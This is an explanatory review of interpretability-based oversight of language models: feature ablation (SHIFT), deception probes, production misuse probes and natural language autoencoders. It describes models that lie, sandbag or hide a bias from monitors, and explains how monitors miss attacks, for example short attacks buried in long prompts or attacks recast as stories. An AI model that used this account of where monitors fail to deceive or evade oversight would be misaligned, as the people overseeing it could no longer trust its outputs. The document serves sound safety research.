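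The unexplained part, ε, accounts for up to 17% of the variance in some activations from the 2024 study. Variance is a poor guide to importance, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the output. On the grammar tasks, the model sometimes depended heavily on ε. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted the model when they removed ε from the running total that each layer passes to the next.

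They also checked how much of the model's behaviour a list of components explains. They set everything outside the list to its average and computed

faithfulness = (m(list) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is now the model's preference for the right verb form. A list of 86 components for one grammar task, short enough for people to annotate, had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Longer lists did much better, but people have to read them.

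The error term ε probably includes rare concepts that a general-purpose autoencoder has no feature for. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tested autoencoders specialised for such concepts on the same biographies and reported a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy. The additional features explained some of what had been error. The paper used labels from the balanced set instead of human judgement to choose which features to ablate, so the result shows that the features exist, but not whether a person would have picked them out.

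Human judgement also has problems, because people interpret a feature mainly from the inputs that activate it. The raters in the 2024 study often described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked its grammatical role, such as "plural nouns". If a description is wrong in this way, ablating the feature will change outputs that the description doesn't cover. Checking which words the ablation makes less likely can catch some of these errors. Marks would also like to interpret a feature by how it interacts with others in the network, but in 2024 he proposed this only as a direction for research.

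The commenter's objection about outside text applies to the passages from the Pile, although Marks and colleagues point out that they used no additional labels or biographies from the dataset. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies would probably have been enough. This would be easy to test by showing people only the biographies of male professors and female nurses and counting how many of the 55 features they reject.

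Marks expects SHIFT to fail completely at telling "true" from "true according to smart humans". He grants that step 1 might list the right features, but in step 2 a person would probably mistake the "true according to smart humans" feature for the "true" feature and keep it. No later step would expose the mistake, because the classifier would still do well on every statement that people can label.

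### Larger models, and damage from ablation

Setting a feature to zero removes everything it contributes, including anything the task needs. In the original experiment, retraining added 4.6 percentage points to profession accuracy, which is a rough estimate of how much accuracy the ablation had removed. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* repeats the experiment on two of Google's open models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, where ablation alone does far worse. The table gives profession accuracy on balanced data.

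| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

On the Gemma models, ablation cut gender accuracy from almost 80% to 51.6% and 52.8%, so most of the gender signal was gone, but the classifiers hardly got better at telling professors from nurses. The ablated features may have carried information about professions too, or the classifiers may never have learned much about professions because gender was enough to fit the training data. Removing so many features may also have pushed every score in the same direction, leaving the old cut-off between the labels in the wrong place. Retraining would fix all three problems, so we can't tell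 from its success which one occurred.

SHIFT's advantage over the concept bottleneck also shrinks as models get larger, from 9.8 points on Pythia-70M to 4.1 and then 1.3. For someone who only wants an accurate classifier, a 1.3-point gain probably doesn't justify reading dozens of features by hand. But an overseer can use those features to learn what the original classifier relied on, whereas a concept bottleneck replaces the classifier without explaining it.

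Ablation can be more selective than this. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) looked for features that link gender with names in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Ablating them reduced a measure of the model's bias about professions by 6% without making it worse at inferring gender from a name (its accuracy rose by 0.75%). Ablation can therefore weaken an undesirable use of gender without erasing the concept, although the reduction here was small.

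Speed is another obstacle. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* notes that the 2024 approach, which uses an autoencoder at every part of every layer, has been applied to Gemma-2-2B but has significant scaling problems. Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning*, adapted the approach to an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma to study how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. CircuitLasso, the faster method in *Scalable Circuit Learning*, takes features from a single layer and fits a regression that predicts the label from as few of them as possible. A person then removes the gender features, as in SHIFT. On Gemma-2-9B this took about 2 minutes of computing instead of 18, not counting the person's time, and reached 96.9% after retraining.

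CircuitLasso is faster because it chooses features without intervening on the model. It therefore finds features that correlate with the label, whether or not the classifier uses them. One connection it found in GPT-2 was between words ending in "-self" and hunger, which the CircuitLasso paper attributes to words that often occur in the same sentences. Including features the classifier doesn't use matters little if the goal is to remove everything about gender. But an overseer who wants to know what a decision depends on would still have to ablate the listed features and see whether the decision changes.

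### Replacing the human judge with a score

Researchers who build autoencoders wanted to use SHIFT to test the quality of the autoencoders, which required removing the person from step 2. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) tried a language model as the judge, on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Scores with and without the judge's filter were closely correlated (r = 0.81), so the judge added little.

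*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated SHIFT under the name spurious correlation removal. It trains a probe to predict the unwanted signal, such as gender, and ablates the n features that contribute most to that probe. The score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where the three accuracies are those of the biased classifier after ablation, the same classifier before ablation, and a classifier trained directly on the intended label. A score of 0 means that ablation recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. As *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains, the test puts ε back after the ablation, so that only the chosen features change, and it doesn't retrain the classifier.

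By this formula, the hand-judged ablation on Pythia-70M would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, while the ablations in *Scalable Circuit Learning* would score only 0.13 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.25 on Gemma-2-9B. Using the automated test, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured similarly low scores for a standard autoencoder on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 0.17 with 10 features ablated and 0.35 with 500. The set-ups differ too much for a close comparison. But most of the recovery on the Gemma models came from retraining, so a score that omits retraining understates how well SHIFT as a whole works.

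Chanin also found that the score is a poor measure of the autoencoders themselves. He saved four autoencoders at 28 points during training and scored each version. When he ablated 500 features, the score fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With the usual 10 features, it fell for two of the four. On artificial data, where he knew the true features, the score fell as the autoencoder's real quality rose, at least when the test ablated many features. He concluded that nobody should use the score to evaluate autoencoders. The 2024 study reported that scores improve during training on average, but it also found that they reached about 85% of their final value in the first tenth of training.

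These problems don't count directly against SHIFT as a method of oversight, because the automated test leaves out the step that matters most for oversight, in which a person notices an unwanted signal that nobody had told them about. The test instead uses gender labels to find the gender features. An overseer with such labels already knows what the unwanted signal is and could check the classifier's answers against it. The test can still show whether an autoencoder keeps gender and profession in separate features.

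### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied language models that screen job applicants, rather than a purpose-built classifier. They gave each model real résumés from information technology, changed only the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the two groups. Every prompt also included one of four wordings of an instruction not to discriminate.

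In the simple version of the test, this instruction kept bias below 2% in the four open models. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the bias of Mistral Small 24B rose from 2% to 11%. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed 6–9% bias when they had to answer just yes or no. The bias disappeared when these models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's text.

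Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written justifications. There was also no mention of either in Claude 4 Sonnet's built-in reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal changed its decision. A monitor reading the output for one application at a time would therefore have had no evidence that demographics affected the decision.

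To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks used something simpler than SHIFT. They ran each model on short, artificial scenarios in which only race or gender varied, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages as the direction for that attribute (after rescaling each number by its usual spread). While the model reads a résumé, the edit changes every activation v to

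v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it. If one group averages +3 and the other −1, every activation ends up at +1. The edit applies at every token and every layer.

It reduced the bias of all four open models to under 2.5% in every setting, and usually to under 1%. The researchers couldn't try it on the commercial models, which don't give outsiders access to their activations. It also worked when they removed the names and signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni network, such as Howard's or Morehouse's, which are historically Black colleges, or Georgetown's or Emory's. Using a direction they had derived from different data about race removed much of the preference. They consider this their best evidence that the models were responding to race rather than to something else a college can suggest.

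The midpoint is meant to limit damage. Setting the directions to zero worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Using the midpoint instead lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than half a percentage point on the first two models, 1.1 points on Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points on Gemma-3 12B.

This is stronger practical evidence than the biographies, because the models are much larger and companies already give this task to AI. It is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown faults, because the researchers chose race and gender in advance and detected the bias with a behavioural test, comparing outputs on paired résumés. The internal method was useful for removing a dependence they already knew about, and it worked across prompts where instructions had failed.

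### Ablating during training

SHIFT and the hiring study both edit a model that has already learned to use the unwanted signal. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a technique from 2025, applies the same idea during fine-tuning. Researchers identify directions for concepts the model should not rely on, then remove those directions from the activations throughout the training. The model can't lower its training loss by using a concept that is missing from its activations, so it has to fit the data another way.

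The optional fourth step of SHIFT already does this on a small scale by retraining the final linear layer while the gender features are set to zero. The newer technique also lets the rest of the model change. This gives the model more ways to get around the ablation during training, such as representing the same concept along a different direction. A model that passes a check of its original directions could therefore still rely on the concept, and an overseer would have to trace its features again after training to find out.

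### The measurement tampering benchmark

Marks wanted the next test to resemble the vault and its cameras more than the biographies. He proposed Redwood Research's measurement tampering benchmark, where a detector has to tell whether sensor readings reflect what happened. The detector gets a trusted set of cases in which the measurements are correct, and a second set without reliable labels, in which some measurements may result from tampering.

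Features about cameras should be easier to recognise than one for "true according to smart humans", but a good classifier might also use the cameras as evidence about the diamond. So the person in step 2 can't reject every feature about cameras, and has to work out whether the classifier is using the camera's picture as evidence or predicting the picture itself. The examples that activate a feature may not be enough to show which.

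Marks hoped that an interpretability method would get the best score on the benchmark, and said that if none could, he would worry about the field's usefulness elsewhere. Later experiments with SHIFT and related methods don't settle whether one can, because *SAEBench*, *Scalable Circuit Learning* and Karvonen and Marks all test on signals that people can label, such as gender and race. In measurement tampering, nobody has the label that would show which classifier is right.

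## Testing for a known fault with a probe

SHIFT suits an overseer who doesn't know in advance which signal a model might be misusing. An overseer who already knows which fault to look for can more simply collect examples of it and train a probe to recognise it from the model's activations. Running a probe takes almost no compute, so it can check every response. Researchers have mostly tried this on deception, and their probes do very well on some tests and little better than guessing on others.

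In this research, a lie is a statement that the model believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses more on strategic deception, where a system tries systematically to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Both definitions depend on what the model believes, so an internal check seems promising but is hard to test.

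### Building the probe

Much of the later work starts from a method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). As described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the overseer takes a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and inserts it as the model's response in two conversations. The instructions tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one and a deceptive person in the other. The two responses are identical, so the probe can't separate them by their wording. The method also ignores the last five tokens, so it uses only activations from before the statement turns out to be true or false.

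Next, the overseer chooses a layer, usually by trying several and keeping the one that works best on spare data, and records the activation h at each remaining token. Logistic regression then finds a direction w and a constant b for

p = sigmoid(w·h + b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

so that p, the estimated probability of deception, is high in the deceptive cases and low in the honest ones. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5. An activation of (3, 2) would score 6 − 2 − 2.5 = 1.5, so p would be 0.82. The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also tries a simpler probe, which takes the average activation in deceptive cases minus the average in truthful ones as its w.

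The overseer needs a threshold to turn scores into flags. The usual method needs no examples of deception. The overseer scores harmless responses, often from Alpaca (a public collection of ordinary requests and answers), and sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them.

Finally, the overseer tests the probe on situations unlike the training data. In one common test, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an inside tip and then has to report to its boss. Such tests matter because a probe can easily do well on unseen examples from the dataset it trained on. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each of ten deception datasets, and nine of the ten probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest of their dataset. Their probes trained on the simple facts did far worse on most of these datasets.

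### The 2025 result and its threshold

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Llama-3.3-70B. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. The 2025 study also reported a recall (the share of bad cases a detector flags) of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe classifies a response by its average score, so the threshold should come from the average scores of the harmless responses. The code instead took the 99th percentile of all their individual token scores. With the threshold corrected, recall fell to 73.2%.

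Suppose, for example, that 95 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, all with low scores, and five more have five tokens each, all with high scores. Only 25 of the 19,025 tokens have high scores, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is a low score. A threshold set there flags all five short responses, which makes the false-positive rate at least 5% instead of 1%. We don't know whether short responses caused the problem in the real data, but the original threshold must have been too low, because recall fell when Cooney and colleagues corrected it.

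The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC, which involves no threshold. But a probe with a high AUROC can still have fairly low recall. If the scores of honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 catches only 56% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 83%.

The 2025 probe also raises false alarms on text that merely involves deception. Natarajan and colleagues found that their version flagged many harmless examples of fiction. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes honest cases that look deceptive, and the 2025 study's probes often had high false-positive rates on them. These include cases where the user asked for sarcasm or "wrong answers only", and where the model spoke as a medieval peasant or translated someone else's deceptive line.

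### Asking the model afterwards

An overseer can add a question such as "Did you answer truthfully?" and read the activations at the token where the model replies, instead of averaging over a response. The question is meant to make the model process whether it lied, and to make the result easiest to read at that token, whatever the conversation was about.

Some earlier studies did this with probes trained on ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on the follow-up itself. They asked models which country a famous city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. They kept only questions that the model could answer correctly under neutral instructions. Then they asked "did you lie in the last message?" and trained the probe on the token where the model says yes or no. An honest model and one that doubles down both say no,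 so the probe can't get every case right by reading the answer. (*Telling FIBS* (2026) goes further and supplies the same reply, "Yes", after asking whether the model responded truthfully.)

The wording of the question made little difference. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, was 0.82 for "did you lie?" and 0.79 for questions about honesty or truthfulness. Asking the follow-up question did not clearly improve accuracy when prompts told the models to lie. On the two Qwen models that Cooney and colleagues studied most closely, their follow-up probe had a median of 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the 2025 recipe. Both did much worse on models that the researchers had trained to lie, though the follow-up probe lost less accuracy.

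### One probe for many kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues ran the 2025 recipe on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and got an average AUROC of only 0.689 over ten datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.518 on sandbagging, far below the 2025 result on a larger model. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie, it was 0.374, which means the probe usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than dishonest ones.

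One of the MASK cases suggests a reason. The model played a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe may flag truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

They then varied the instructions in the training pairs. Sixteen pairs each targeted one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or a white lie, and others expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different words. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. The training facts explained 2.5%, the choice of tokens 0.6%, and the layer 2.7%, although they compared only three layers.

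| Probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last row is optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the winner for each dataset after seeing the scores. When they chose the best probe using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new test data for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the top three specialised probes in only eight. Six of the 16 probes gave nearly interchangeable scores, so the model probably doesn't have a separate direction for every kind of deception that people can name.

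Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. This seems sensible, but specialised probes still detect some kinds poorly. The best one for sandbagging, a probe that targets concealment, has an AUROC of 0.657, so about a third of the time it scores an honest response as more deceptive than a sandbagging one. An overseer could run several probes together, as Natarajan and colleagues also suggest, but false alarms add up. Five probes that each independently flag 1% of harmless responses would together flag 4.9%.

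### What the model has to believe

To score a lie detector, someone has to label each test response as a lie or not, and the right label depends on what the model believed when it gave the response. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined existing test sets and found many labels doubtful for this reason.

In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. The answer is dishonest by MASK's rules, but Gemini may have been playing a part, and an actor who says something false on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher.

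Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped its MASK roles when they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake.

A false answer may also be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice might do so without aiming to mislead them. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably only learned that whining opens doors. Researchers can likewise change the evidence a model has about its audience and see whether its deception adapts.

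Researchers can label deception from a model's chain of thought when the model writes out its intention to deceive. But all the labelled cases then contain such text, so a probe might learn to detect the text and miss deception that the model doesn't write down. Training a model to hold a known belief also leaves the labels uncertain, because someone still has to check that the model holds that belief.

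Cooney and colleagues attempted such a check. They trained models to believe secretly that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing. The models state the belief in their reasoning, but they could be imitating the examples of that reasoning they were trained on. The researchers therefore also gave them tasks where the belief matters indirectly, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, which has different forms for men and women. Models trained from one base model acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases, and those trained from the other did so in 78%. This is better evidence than most model organisms come with, but Cooney and colleagues point out that it is circular to some extent, because proving that a model is lying is itself a kind of lie detection. Test sets therefore contain only lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting.

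Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid part of the problem by counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. They chose this definition because users see the same falsehood whether or not the model means to deceive. The definition is good for catching false content, but a detector that performs well under it may still be poor at recognising an intention to deceive.

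### Topic, state, or something the model acts on

A deception probe might detect a topic, such as text about lying, or a state, such as the model representing its own statement as false. It might instead detect something that the model also uses to produce its output. Any of these can produce a high score on the same test, so telling them apart takes further experiments.

To check whether a probe is responding to the topic of deception, the overseer can test it on honest cases that involve deception, such as the translated lines in *Position*. If the probe flags those, it is at least partly detecting the topic. The same approach can expose a dependence on style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) concludes that probes trained on narrow data appear to rely on hedging and shorter responses, and that more varied training data helps.

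To test for a state, the overseer needs cases in which the state and whatever usually accompanies it come apart. Von Klinski and colleagues built three such datasets:

- **Likelihood.** Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
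- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers are "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it.

All eight earlier probes they tried failed at least one of these tests. They also tested probes on true and false answers given under the same role-playing instructions, so that a probe couldn't succeed by telling the instructions apart, and many failed this test too. Their own probe, trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three tests. That is encouraging, but they designed it after finding out what made the others fail.

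Instructions are a particular concern because they are the only difference between the 2025 recipe's training pairs. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes still separated the instructions when the responses gave no answer and so could not be lies. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 on lies that Llama models told under instruction, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies they told spontaneously. These results suggest that some probes may be detecting the instruction itself, though Natarajan and colleagues interpret the importance of the instructions as a sign that probes detect intent.

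Testing whether the model acts on what the probe detects requires an intervention. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that steering QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, along a deception probe's direction made it give fake answers to harmful maths questions much more or much less often, depending on the sign of the steering. This shows that the direction can affect the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model normally relies on that direction, because steering can push activations to values they wouldn't otherwise take.

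Ablation tests reliance more directly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared features that contribute only to the probe's score with features that the model also uses. Ablating the first group shifted the probe's score by 0.24 in relative terms but had much less effect on the model's answers. Ablating the second group shifted the score by only 0.05 but changed the answers more. Most of those changes were from "true" to "false", so the ablation didn't make the model honest. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe depends heavily on it but changing it barely affects the model's output.

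A single ablation can also impair the model without erasing the information the probe was trained to find. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), removing the probe's direction (the same edit as in the hiring study, but with b set to zero) impaired the model more than removing any of 200 control directions, but the information was still there. The overseer should therefore train a new probe after the ablation before concluding that the information is gone.

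A probe can work as an alarm even if the model doesn't act on what the probe detects. If lying always produces some by-product in the activations, a probe for that by-product can catch lies. The causal test matters more if the overseer wants to explain why the model gave its answer, or expects conditions in which the by-product and the lying might not occur together.

### When bad cases are rare

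Even a good probe mostly raises false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000,000 steps and 1 in 1,000 is bad. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 900 of the 1,000 bad steps. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless steps, which is 9,990. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. In general, if π is the share of bad cases, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

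rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

For half of the flags to be right in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the overseer would need to test over 3,000 harmless cases, even if none of them raised a false alarm. A threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca responses may flag a very different share of an agent's actions at work.

A more practical solution is to use the probe to choose which steps go to a slower and more accurate reader, which might be a person or another language model. Suppose the reader also catches 90% of the bad steps it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It reads 10,890 steps instead of a million and flags 810 bad ones and about 100 harmless ones, so 89% of its flags are right. But the two stages together miss 190 bad steps, compared with 100 for the probe alone.

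This assumes that the reader is no more likely to wrongly flag the probe's false alarms than other harmless steps. If the reader wrongly flagged 20% of those false alarms, only 29% of its flags would be right. It therefore helps if the two stages make different mistakes. The overseer can also lower the probe's threshold to miss fewer bad steps, provided the reader can handle the extra cases.

### Probes in production

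Google and Anthropic each described a two-stage system of this kind in January 2026. Both systems look for misuse by users, not for faults in the model such as deception. Misuse is easier to label because an expert can usually tell whether a request or exchange is harmful without knowing what the model believes.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for flagging ordinary requests, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging harmless questions about security. Flagging ordinary requests has such a high weight because attacks are rare. The table compares two of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor.

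| Error | Simple average probe | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags short ordinary requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags short, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

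The simple probe averages over all tokens, so a short attack hardly affects its score when the rest of the prompt is hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time, giving more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as important, and uses the highest result as its score. Training on long prompts also fixed the problem, but it cost 22 times as much.

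Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the 8% of cases where the probe's output was least certain, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large. Google used these findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

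*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads all of the model's layers while the model writes, because using fewer layers let more attacks through. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters.

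If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's. The two work well together partly because their errors are less alike than those of two classifiers. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the classifier read. An earlier version had refused 0.38%. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power that a large classifier would have needed to read everything.

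The refusal rate doesn't show how many refused requests were harmless. To test robustness, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness, but none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

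## Reading internal states when the fault is not known in advance

A probe can find only the kind of fault it was trained to find. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or Korean. The likely cause was a mistake in the training data, and nobody would have thought to build a probe for it. SHIFT can reveal a signal that nobody guessed, but only if the sparse autoencoder has a feature for it.

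Newer methods describe a model's activations in words, which an overseer can read to look for anything unexpected. But the descriptions can be wrong, and there is usually no known correct answer to check them against.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed one such method at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training repeats these steps:

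1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record an activation h, usually from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They rescale it to length 1.
2. They put h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token, and the verbaliser writes a description z of under 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and outputs a vector R(z).
4. The error is the squared distance between the two vectors, ‖h − R(z)‖².
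5. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbaliser: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones with the smallest errors.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

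A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This process can't start with two plain copies of the model, because neither has ever received a middle-layer activation as input, and the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these lists, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4. They acknowledge that this biases the descriptions in unknown ways. In early experiments without this initial training, some runs ended in garbled text even though the score went up.

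That failure shows that the training objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. A false sentence that leads the reconstructor to the right vector earns the same reward as a true one. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text in ordinary English, but it doesn't check whether the claims are true.

The pair could also develop a private code, in which the descriptions carry information that the reconstructor can decode but a human reader can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

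### Invented detail

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention. The name still indicates the right subject, which may be why training doesn't eliminate errors like this. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat throughout training, so longer training doesn't seem to solve the problem.

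Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The researchers therefore look for themes and repeated claims, and try to confirm anything important by another method.

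These habits were observed in claims about the text, which anyone can check. An overseer mostly wants to know about the model's plans or suspicions, and nobody has measured how often descriptions of those are made up.

In October 2026, Denamganaï tested whether true descriptions can at least be distinguished from similar false ones. He ran a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on real conversations between users and chatbots. A separate model then made one claim in each of the NLA's descriptions false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a conversation about trademark compliance. He used the NLA's own reconstructor to convert both versions into vectors, and picked the version whose vector was closer to the real activation.

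| Competing description | How often the original won | Extra error from the competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) | 23.86° |
| Same description with one false claim | 60.2% | 0.06° |
| Same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48–51% | 0.05° |

The angles measure how much further from the real activation the reconstruction falls. Changing a claim from true to false barely moves it. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78° on average, so the reconstructor was more disturbed by new wording than by a falsehood. (Paraphrases still did little harm overall, which suggests that a private code doesn't explain the result.)

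The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so it is compatible with guessing. Denamganaï attributes this to training, which tests only whether a description can be used to recover its own activation, not whether it rules out a rival account. This seems to be a correct reading of the objective, though he tested only one NLA, much smaller than Anthropic's.

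His test also assumes that the original description was true, which is doubtful because NLAs invent details so often. If half of the altered claims had been false to begin with, the judge would have been right about half the time by chance in those cases, and a 60.2% average would mean that it was right about 70% of the time in the others. All the altered claims were about the conversation, so the test doesn't measure how well NLAs describe intentions, and Denamganaï notes that they could do better or worse at that. The test does show that a description can match its activation very well and still be unreliable about a particular claim.

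### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

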